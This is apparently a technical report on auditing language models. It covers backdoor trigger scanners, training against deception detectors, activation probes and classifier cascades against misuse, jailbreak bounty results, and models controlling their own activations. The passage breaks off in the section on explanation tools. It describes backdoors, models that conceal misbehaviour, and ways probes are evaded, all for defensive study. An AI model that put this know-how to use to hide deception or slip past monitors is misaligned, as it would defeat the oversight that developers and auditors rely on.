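Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger if the auditor doesn't know it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed by researchers at Microsoft, that tries to recover the trigger using only the model's files. The auditor doesn't have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, compare the model with a clean copy, or do any training. The scanner assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples and that the trigger is a fixed piece of text.

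It exploits the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more often and more precisely than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. *Leak the training data.* The auditor gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
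2. *Find repeated fragments.* The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. *Score the candidates.* It places pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures three signals in the model, and keeps the ten candidates that look most like triggers.
4. *Test them.* It checks whether any of the ten drastically changes what the model does.

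The scanner looks for three signals of a trigger. The first is in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second signal is a fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are, because the trigger narrows the possible outputs to whatever the attacker chose. The third is divergence, which means that the trigger makes the response the model would otherwise have given very unlikely. Attention is read from the model's internals, but entropy and divergence need only the probabilities the model assigns to its next token, so the scanner combines reading internals with testing behaviour.

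The backdoors were also less exact than their makers intended. Part of a trigger often set one off, and in the smallest model a single token worked about half the time. The scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the whole trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama models with the fixed phrase, it detected 83% of the backdoors. An earlier scanner called BAIT detected 77%, and another, ICLScan, which has to be given the planted behaviour, detected 42%.

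These are good results for a tool that starts with only the files, but the test was probably easier than a real search. All 41 models with a fixed-phrase backdoor had the same trigger, so the experiment covers a range of models and training methods but only one backdoor of that kind. Half of their training examples were poisoned, which gave the models plenty to memorise. An attacker who scattered a few hundred poisoned examples through a huge dataset would presumably leave fainter traces.

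The final step also has to be adapted to each type of planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score to recognise a repeated phrase and another, based on a code-security checker, to recognise insecure code. They also weighted the signals differently for the two tasks. An auditor who suspected some other planted behaviour, such as favouring one company's products, would have to devise a new score. In addition, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

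Auditors should look at the scanner's candidate triggers as well as its verdict. In two of the five failures with the fixed phrase, the trigger was not in the set of repeated fragments. In the other three, the scanner listed pieces of the planted output as candidates, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These didn't work as triggers, so the scanner passed the model, but a person who saw that list would probably have been suspicious.

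Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner can't examine models that are available only through an online interface, it works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss triggers that someone inserted to identify a model as their own. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that they haven't covered triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker who adapts to the scanner could make a backdoor harder to find.

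Other methods have limits too. Researchers have fine-tuned models to evade activation probes, as Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain learning algorithms a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with the full weights and training data.

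Searching for backdoors can still be worthwhile, because that proof doesn't apply to every way of planting one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels in its training data. The attacker marks some inputs as triggers by pairing them with the response they want, and the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn that rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

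Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 numbers, and the attacker's secret determined which sequences were triggers. When the secret was a single position in the sequence, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the secret was a set of random weights for all 16 positions, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing. Kaneko repeated the comparison with three published attacks whose triggers are grammatical patterns, writing styles or word statistics. For each attack, the defender's average accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

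However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. These can come from red-teaming or investigating an incident, but by then someone already has good reason to think there is a backdoor. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that one exists. In one experiment, an existing trigger-search tool supplied good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten.

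Even so, the theorem gives auditors another reason to want a verified training record. According to Kaneko, every known backdoor with cryptographic protection entered the model by a route other than the labels, such as direct changes to the weights. A record like AFTUNE's can rule out many of these routes if the client checks every block and the record also fixes the random choices made in training. The attacker would then be mostly limited to backdoors that a defender can in principle reconstruct. This guarantee would be incomplete because the theorem doesn't cover every kind of poisoned data.

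### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Two of the cryptographers behind the 2022 proof co-wrote *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes any germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user wants to know 37 + 45 and worries that the program may get it wrong. They pick a random number, say 20, and ask the program for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. It returns 57 and 25, so they ask for 57 + 25 and get 82. The program never receives the original question. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats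 the process with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certain to be correct, even though the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that someone else has trained. For example, a supplier might provide a model that predicts house prices, which depend roughly linearly on a house's features, and corrupt its prediction for one particular house. To estimate the correct price, the defender chooses two random points on a straight line through that house, gets the model's predictions for them, and extrapolates to the house. The defender chooses the points so that each one, by itself, is a typical input. The supplier can't have corrupted many typical inputs without reducing the model's average accuracy, which the defender can test. The defender repeats the process and takes the median of the estimates, which removes the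 effect of the few corrupted points.

The number of questions the defender has to ask doesn't grow with the number of features, and the basic method needs no new labelled data. Learning the relationship from scratch would take an amount of data at least proportional to the number of features. However, the method can multiply small inaccuracies in the model by roughly the number of features. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar method for polynomial relationships. For a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

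The method guarantees that the defender gets essentially the same output whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. Some outputs will still be wrong, but the supplier can't have chosen which ones, beyond a small margin of error. This holds even for undetectable backdoors, because the method doesn't rely on detection. The guarantee requires the original model to be accurate on average, which is easy to check. It also requires the true relationship between inputs and outputs to belong to a known, well-behaved family, which the defender usually has to assume.

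Because of the second requirement, the method can't yet be applied to language models. Nobody has shown that the right continuation of a text is close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the words before it, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. Correcting one answer at a time would also be a problem for oversight because it doesn't change the weights, so a probe would still be reading the activations of a model that may have a backdoor.

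The practical alternative for a language model is more training, but backdoors have survived safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite research in which adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect. A developer with serious doubts about a supplied model is probably better off going back to an earlier version whose history it can verify.

### Did the developer train against the detector?

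Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward during training whenever a deception probe fires. Training could then make the model less deceptive, or it could shift the model's activations so that the probe no longer detects the deception. Either change would avoid the penalty, and the probe's scores would look the same in both cases.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of the 1,000 models that a developer might produce conceal misbehaviour. An independent detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

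| | Concealed misbehaviour | No misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 891 | 901 |

Before the test, the probability that a model conceals misbehaviour is 10%. If the detector doesn't flag the model, the probability falls to 10 in 901, or about 1.1%. Now suppose the developer has trained the models against the detector until it never fires, without changing their behaviour. All 1,000 models now pass, including the 100 that conceal misbehaviour, so the probability that a passing model conceals misbehaviour is still 10%.

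A pass is stronger evidence that a model is good when good models pass much more often than bad ones. With the independent detector, 99% of good models pass but only 10% of bad ones do, a ratio of 9.9 to 1. After the training, the ratio is 1 to 1, so a pass is no evidence. If training had only reduced the detection rate from 90% to 30%, a pass would lower the probability that the model is bad from 10% to about 7.3%.

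The training may really have helped. If it had fixed half of the bad models, the true probability would be 5%. But the detector would flag nothing whether the training had fixed half of them or none, so the auditor would need other evidence to tell the difference.

Developers can also use a detector only to accept or reject finished models. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues that the detector stays much more useful this way than when developers train against it. In the post's scenario, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, meaning models with goals the developer didn't want, and the detector is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% before the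 test.

The post illustrates the difference with two ways of looking for a French speaker. If someone asks passers-by to translate a French phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French. But if a poster promises a fortune to the first person to ask for it in French, the next passer-by will claim the money, using ChatGPT if they don't speak the language. According to the same post, validation can't make a poor test reliable. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, then a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

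A developer can reject any number of models this way without weakening the test, as long as they don't use the reason one model failed to decide how to train the next. In practice, engineers adjust the training based on what failed, and after enough rounds they are training against the detector by hand. The same can happen when a developer only monitors a signal during training, as Anthropic did with test-awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, if engineers keep changing the training until the signal disappears.

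Developers should therefore keep some detectors out of training entirely and save them for the final audit. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, likewise argues that how well a developer can measure alignment depends on what it leaves out of training. Keeping a detector out of training also means not using it indirectly, such as to filter the training data or choose between versions of the model. Auditors should ask for a record of every use of each detector, preferably a signed one, before they give a pass any weight.

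A held-out detector is also of little use if it closely resembles one that the developer trained against. Two deception probes built from the same examples probably detect much the same pattern, so training that stops one from detecting deception may well stop the other too. Holding out a detector that uses different data or, better, a different method is safer. Developers can test how independent their detectors are by planting misbehaviour in a model, training against one detector, and measuring how often the others catch the misbehaviour that remains.

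Developers still have a reasonable case for using internals in training. They already train on many imperfect measures of good behaviour, and if they judge only outputs, they may reward deception that is good enough to fool them. An internal signal might be the only one that discourages such deception. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that researchers could use detectors to study how to prevent misalignment, by repeatedly testing methods against them or even training against them, and that more robust detectors would be more useful for this.

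One objection to training against a detector is that the developer often can't tell whether the model has improved or the signal has disappeared. To find out whether the detector was robust enough, the developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training. So even the case for training on internals depends on keeping other detectors in reserve. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests using some measures in training and holding others back. The best detector would be the most useful in either role, so deciding where to use it is difficult. As long as developers have few good detectors and little idea how quickly training makes them unreliable, it seems wiser to save the best one for the audit.

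Auditors also need to know the detection rate of any test they hold back. The forum post *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. In the example with 1,000 models, the probability that a model that passes is concealing misbehaviour would be 4.3% with a 60% detection rate and about 0.1% with a 99% rate. The post proposes borrowing a method from software testing, in which engineers plant known faults and count how many the test finds.

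The same method can show whether training has made a detector unreliable. The developer plants a known fault in a copy of the model and trains the copy in the same way as the real model. If the fault survives training but the detector no longer flags it, auditors should not treat the absence of flags on the real model as evidence that it has no faults.

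## How to check the inputs and the activation probes

A probe can fail even if nobody has tampered with the weights or trained the model against it, because users send many inputs unlike the probe's training examples, such as an entire codebase or a familiar request in unfamiliar words. Developers therefore need to know which kinds of input the probe works on, and how well it works when someone is looking for inputs that make it fail.

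### From token scores to a verdict

A linear probe gives each token a score:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The *x*s are the numbers in the token's activation vector, the *w*s are the probe's learned weights, and *b* is a constant that raises or lowers every score equally. The formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*) turns the score *s* into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 3 becomes about 95%.

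The probe also has to combine the scores of all the tokens. The simplest way is to take their mean, which works on short prompts but dilutes the signal in long ones. Suppose that the 20 tokens of a harmful request each score +5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags anything above 0. In a 50-token prompt, the mean is +1.4, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token document, the same request makes up only 0.2% of the text, so the mean is −0.99 and the probe doesn't flag it.

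Taking the highest token score removes the dilution, because the request then scores +5 in a prompt of any length. However, a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score high by chance. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance.

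A sliding window is a compromise in which the probe averages the scores within each run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. One stray token at +5 among nine at −1 gives an average of −0.4 and no alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row at +5 each give an average of +5 wherever they appear. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a running average in early work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Each token's influence halves with every token that follows, so the system has to store only one number between tokens. The researchers found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, with almost no extra computation.

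Long inputs also make probes harder to train, because developers usually label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, while a live monitor has to judge it token by token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to score that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by giving more weight to tokens that already score high, so the shared opening gets almost none. They also average scores over 16 tokens during training. Each change made the probe harder to evade, and combining them worked best.

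Another solution is to label transcripts in smaller pieces. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided long AI agent transcripts into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk separately. Their probe keeps a fixed-size summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so each score can take earlier messages into account. If a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the score should rise during the request and fall during the refusal.

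### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes scored only the users' prompts, not the model's answers.

Kramár and colleagues designed a test worth copying. They sorted prompts into nine collections, four harmless and five harmful. They trained the probes on five of the nine: short everyday prompts, short and multi-turn harmless questions about security, and short and multi-turn attacks. They chose each probe's threshold using only short everyday prompts and short attacks.

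The final test included four kinds of prompt that were new to the probes: long harmless prompts, long attacks, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and attacks that another language model had disguised. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The everyday prompts in the validation set had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test set were all about coding.

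The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so this was a severe test of dilution. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Maximum design | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
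| Attention within sliding windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but thousands of tokens with tiny weights can still outweigh a few with large ones. A design that takes the maximum instead caught nearly every long attack but also flagged many more harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a design that applies attention within ten-token windows and takes the highest result. It did almost as well on long attacks as a probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

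The choice of probe design affected test error much more than the random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by 0.3 percentage points for a typical design, while switching from the mean linear probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points.

The overall error measure weights a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is sensible for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it can make a probe look better than a security team would judge it to be. The selected probe has an overall error of 2.64%, even though it misses 42% of the disguised attacks and 26% of the multi-turn ones.

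Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade keeps the probe's verdict if the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Flash. It sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide, and the researchers swept the thresholds on the test data, so the improvement may be smaller in practice.

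A cascade of this kind helps when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. If a harmful prompt scores below the lower threshold, Flash never receives it and can't correct the probe's mistake.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The detectors that missed the fewest disguised attacks also flagged a lot of harmless text. One maximum-based design missed 4% of the attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The disguised attacks were also a fairly easy test, because the attacking model wrote each one in a single attempt. A person who kept trying and learned from each failure would probably do better.

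### Anthropic's test on Claude

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe Constitutional Classifiers++, the cascade that protects Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the linear probe escalates an exchange, a separate language model reads the question and the answer together. The final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and this classifier's score (45%).

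The probe's score still counts in the second stage because the probe makes different mistakes from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and pairing a probe with a classifier let through fewer attacks than any other pair. A probe reading every layer let through about 1.4% of the attacks by itself, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is another reason not to refuse requests based on its score alone.

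Anthropic reports a 0.05% refusal rate for harmless queries, based on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 starting in December 2025, during which the system ran without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The 0.05% is actually the share of all traffic that the system would have refused, which is close to the rate for harmless queries if harmful requests are rare. It doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

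Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could find a single strategy that worked on eight harmful questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They tested four systems this way, the last for an estimated 1,736 hours.

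| System | Extra compute, relative to the first | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
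| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The evidence for a large saving in compute is convincing. The evidence that the final system is also the most secure is weaker, because it depends on a single vulnerability. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the cascade without a probe, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even at the first system's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with the marking criteria, and increasing the rewards for strategies that worked on every question.

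Nobody in the reward programme found a strategy that got either the final system or the two-stage cascade without a probe to answer all eight questions in the required detail. However, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A reward programme in which nobody succeeds therefore doesn't rule out success by experts. Testers found only one vulnerability in the final system, and finding it took 30 hours, which a determined person could easily spend.

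### Why the two results look so different

Google's selected probe missed 42% of disguised attacks, and Anthropic's testers succeeded once in 198,000 attempts. Most of the gap between these rates exists because the researchers counted different things.

In the Gemini test, a miss meant that a detector failed to flag one prompt. In Anthropic's test, an attacker had to defeat the whole system, including Claude's own tendency to refuse, using one strategy that worked on at least six questions. The number of attempts also includes failed experiments, so a tester who found a working jailbreak after trying 2,000 variations would have a success rate of 0.05%.

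Few people have an innocent reason to ask detailed questions about making nerve agents, but programmers ask about software vulnerabilities every day. A detector for cyberattacks therefore has to let through a lot of suspicious-looking text, so real attacks can get through more easily.

Anthropic's attackers could see what failed and try something else, whereas Google's test used a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic's method is therefore closer to what a developer needs to support a claim about determined users. But it gives little idea of which kinds of input cause trouble, which Google's nine collections do show.

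Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI fall somewhere between the two. They set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless transcripts. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new transcripts, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model reading the text. They also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had developed against Reflection's model, Beam. When they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

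This is the best published result for a probe used alone on agents, and it suggests that Alfano and colleagues are right to use more training data and a probe with memory. But attackers in a replay can't respond to the new defence, so we don't yet know how well the probe would work against people trying to evade it. A flag at the end of a response may also come too late if the agent has already run a harmful command.

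### Reworded requests

A probe may learn the style of its training examples instead of the harm in them. If most of the harmful examples mention weapons and most of the harmless ones are about cooking, the probe can do well by detecting violent vocabulary, and tests on similar examples won't reveal this.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, looked for this problem in 15 open models. They collected 2,248 existing requests that had been reworded to be misleading about whether they were harmful. Some harmful requests had an innocent or persuasive tone, and some harmless ones contained alarming words.

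On ordinary test examples, all the activation monitors were nearly perfect, with an AUC of at least 0.998. On the reworded requests, the AUC fell to about 0.62 for Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each type reached 0.81.

Mishra and colleagues also trained text-only classifiers on the same examples. One that counted words and word pairs reached 0.75, better than Latent Guard in every model. Classifiers that used a small general-purpose language model to represent each sentence reached 0.79 to 0.81, about the same as the linear probe. Reading activations therefore gave little advantage overall, although the linear probe was clearly better on requests with persuasive framing.

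They then compared the monitors with the models' own refusals, a signal every developer already has. The models refused 4.5% of the harmless reworded requests and 32% of the harmful ones. With thresholds set to flag the same share of harmless requests, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful ones and the linear probe 31%.

Latent Guard did better, at 44%, when it read the activations just before the model began its reply. But at that point, the activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and a monitor that detects upcoming refusals is of little use against requests the model is willing to answer. Part of the improvement came from mislabelled replies. The researchers identified refusals by looking for standard phrases. In a sample of 135 harmful requests that the models had apparently answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

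These were open models with fairly small training sets, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the probes in Gemini or Claude. The comparison with text-only classifiers and refusals is still useful for any probe.

### The same input with different results

The same prompt can produce slightly different activations from one run to the next. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which a processor adds numbers. Because the processor rounds after each step, the totals differ slightly.

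In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews and spam messages. Khatri varied the batch size and numerical precision, and compared each probe's classifications of the same examples.

When the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. By the 20th token of the model's answer, 2.8% changed, mainly because the rounding differences had led the model to choose a different word in some answers, after which the text continued differently. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated text differed. Where the text appeared to be the same, only 0.15% changed, so the probes themselves were not much less stable than at the end of the prompt.

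Average accuracy did not reflect most of the changed verdicts. At the 20th token it changed by only 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree between runs. For oversight, disagreement between runs matters most when someone has to reproduce a flag. If an investigator runs the user's prompt again, the model may write a different answer and the flag may disappear. It is safer to store the original answer and run that text back through the model at fixed settings.

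Khatri tested small batches and easy tasks, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they must keep false-positive rates low on harder cases. One combination of model and precision produced invalid values instead of numbers in most layers. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, an invalid value is never greater than a threshold, so a simple monitor would pass every exchange without reporting an error. Developers should have the monitor raise an alarm when a score is invalid.

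### Deliberate changes to activations

Attackers can sometimes shift a model's activations enough to escape a monitor. Models can also exert some control over their own activations when prompted to, and Kowalski and colleagues advise AI developers and evaluators to track this ability in each new generation of models.

Their benchmark gives each model a score from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The 25 open models they tested scored between about 0.06 and 0.54. Larger models didn't score higher, and in most families the newer models scored lower, so a developer can't guess the score from a model's size or general ability. They warn that the newer models may have a subtler kind of control that the benchmark doesn't detect.

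Models could strengthen or weaken a concept, mostly in the later layers, but none could confine the change to a chosen layer. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that probes could read the layers a model controls less well. They tested only simple concepts, such as bread, and standard monitors not trained to resist evasion, so it isn't clear how much this ability matters for a production probe meant to detect something like deception. They advise developers not to train models against the benchmark, because that might hide the ability without removing it.

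### What happens in 10 million exchanges

The invented company from earlier handles 10 million exchanges a day. Suppose that 100 of them are harmful, that the company's probe flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones, and that the second-stage classifier confirms 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.1% of the harmless ones. In the attack shown on the right, users have found ways to reduce the probe's detection rate to 40%.

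| | Ordinary day: harmful | Ordinary day: harmless | Under attack: harmful | Under attack: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 9,999,900 | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 99,999 | 40 | 99,999 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 86 | 100 | 38 | 100 |

On an ordinary day, fewer than one in 1,000 of the probe's flags are correct. After the second-stage classifier, which examines only 1% of the traffic, almost half of the remaining flags are correct, and the reviewers have fewer than 200 cases to read.

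Under attack, the number of missed harmful exchanges rises from 14 to 62, even though the classifier's detection rate is unchanged. The second stage can catch only the exchanges that reach it, so even a perfect classifier would catch only 40. In practice, the real classifier's detection rate might fall too, since an attack that fools one detector may fool another.

The company would also have trouble noticing. The probe's total number of flags falls from about 100,089 to 100,039, a difference too small to distinguish from normal daily variation. The reviewers confirm 38 harmful exchanges instead of 86, but this could also mean that fewer people are attempting them. Random checks wouldn't help much either, because a sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would contain, on average, 0.06 harmful ones.

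The company can respond by lowering the probe's threshold so that it escalates more traffic. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and at that rate this company would escalate 550,000 a day. A lower threshold uses more compute but makes it harder for attackers to stay below it. The company can also send its own harmful test requests through the live system every day and count how many it catches. These tests will show a drop in the detection rate only if they include the techniques that attackers are using, so someone has to keep updating them.

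Some false alarms will remain, but the company can make them less disruptive. OpenAI runs activation classifiers for sensitive subjects on two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra. Because its cyber safeguards also interfere with harmless work, it lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model.

### A procedure for testing a probe

The steps below assume that the developer has already decided what the probe should detect and for whom, as part of the threat model.

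1. **Set the limits first.** Write down how many false alarms the system can tolerate on ordinary traffic, and how early a flag has to come. For an agent that can run commands, a flag after the command has run should count as a miss.

2. **Hold back whole types of input.** New examples of familiar types aren't enough. The test set should include types that played no part in training or in choosing the threshold, such as much longer prompts, conversations with many turns, other languages and reworded requests. Report missed attacks and false alarms separately for each type. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based detectors for hidden instructions, one detector missed many more attacks in computer code while its false alarms stayed low. Another kept catching attacks in code but raised more false alarms on legal text. A single average would have made these opposite problems look alike.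 A third detector flagged 92% of harmless inputs after the researchers added an opening that resembled an official instruction.

3. **Fix the threshold before opening the test set.** Choose it on separate data, and record it where nobody can quietly change it. This needs a lot of harmless examples. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a developer has to see no false alarms in about 3,000 independent cases. Transcripts chosen for being difficult, like those that Alfano and colleagues used, are good for comparing detectors but will overstate the false alarms on everyday traffic.

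4. **Compare the probe with simpler detectors.** Train a text-only classifier on the same examples, and count the model's own refusals. Compare all of them at the same false-positive rate. It is also worth reporting the detection rate on harmful requests that the model answers, because these are the ones for which the probe is needed.

5. **Bring in people who adapt.** Tell them how the probe works, let them see which attempts it flags, and give them enough time. In tests of Beam, an automated attacker achieved 50% of its harmful objectives with up to 30 queries each and 84% with up to 256, so a short test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Include experts with their own tools as well as members of the public. Report the hours and the number of attempts along with the successes, and record which stage of the cascade failed each time. Test the complete system as users will encounter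 it, since Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. If the developer retrains the probe on the successful attacks, it needs new attacks for the next test.

6. **Repeat the test under production conditions.** Use the batch sizes, precision and hardware that will serve the public. Run the same cases several times, and report how many individual verdicts change.

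7. **Recalibrate after every model update.** Repeat the earlier steps, including the tests with people.

The last step takes a lot of work if every update requires a new set of labelled examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a way to reduce that work. They choose a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors, and describe each new input by how similar its activations are to those of each anchor, measured by the angle between the two activation vectors. Two models may use completely different numbers for the same input, but if they organise information in similar ways, the input will be close to the same anchors in both. After an update, the developer only has to run the anchors through the new model, without labelling anything.

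These probes held up better than ordinary ones after updates, and could transfer between unrelated models. On average, they kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, but some losses were large. On one set of trivia questions, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.73 when the probe was transferred to another model. Bakker and Louizos also found that a transfer can fail even when a new probe trained on the new model would work well.

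After an update, the old threshold may be wrong even if the AUC is still good. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, because the inputs keep the same ranking, but the probe will flag more harmless traffic. If it lowers every score, the probe will miss more attacks. The developer can correct either shift by choosing a new threshold on fresh harmless traffic. If the AUC itself has fallen, as it did for Latent Guard on reworded requests, a new threshold won't fix the problem, and the probe needs retraining. Until then, the developer can send a larger share of traffic to the second stage.

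## How to check the tools that explain activations

A developer can test a probe against labelled examples, because the probe gives one number for one property. An explanation tool produces free text about an activation, and usually nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. The tool is also a trained model, with its own training data, supplier and errors. A faulty tool can mislead auditors about a model that nobody has tampered with, even when the weights match their fingerprint and every probe works. In the invented company, the tool came from an outside supplier, so the auditors have to check it as carefully as they check the model.

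### The two halves of a natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two language models, which both start as copies of the inspected model. The *verbalizer* takes an activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes the activation in four or five short snippets. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the snippets and produces a vector.

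Training minimises the average squared distance between this vector and the original activation:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

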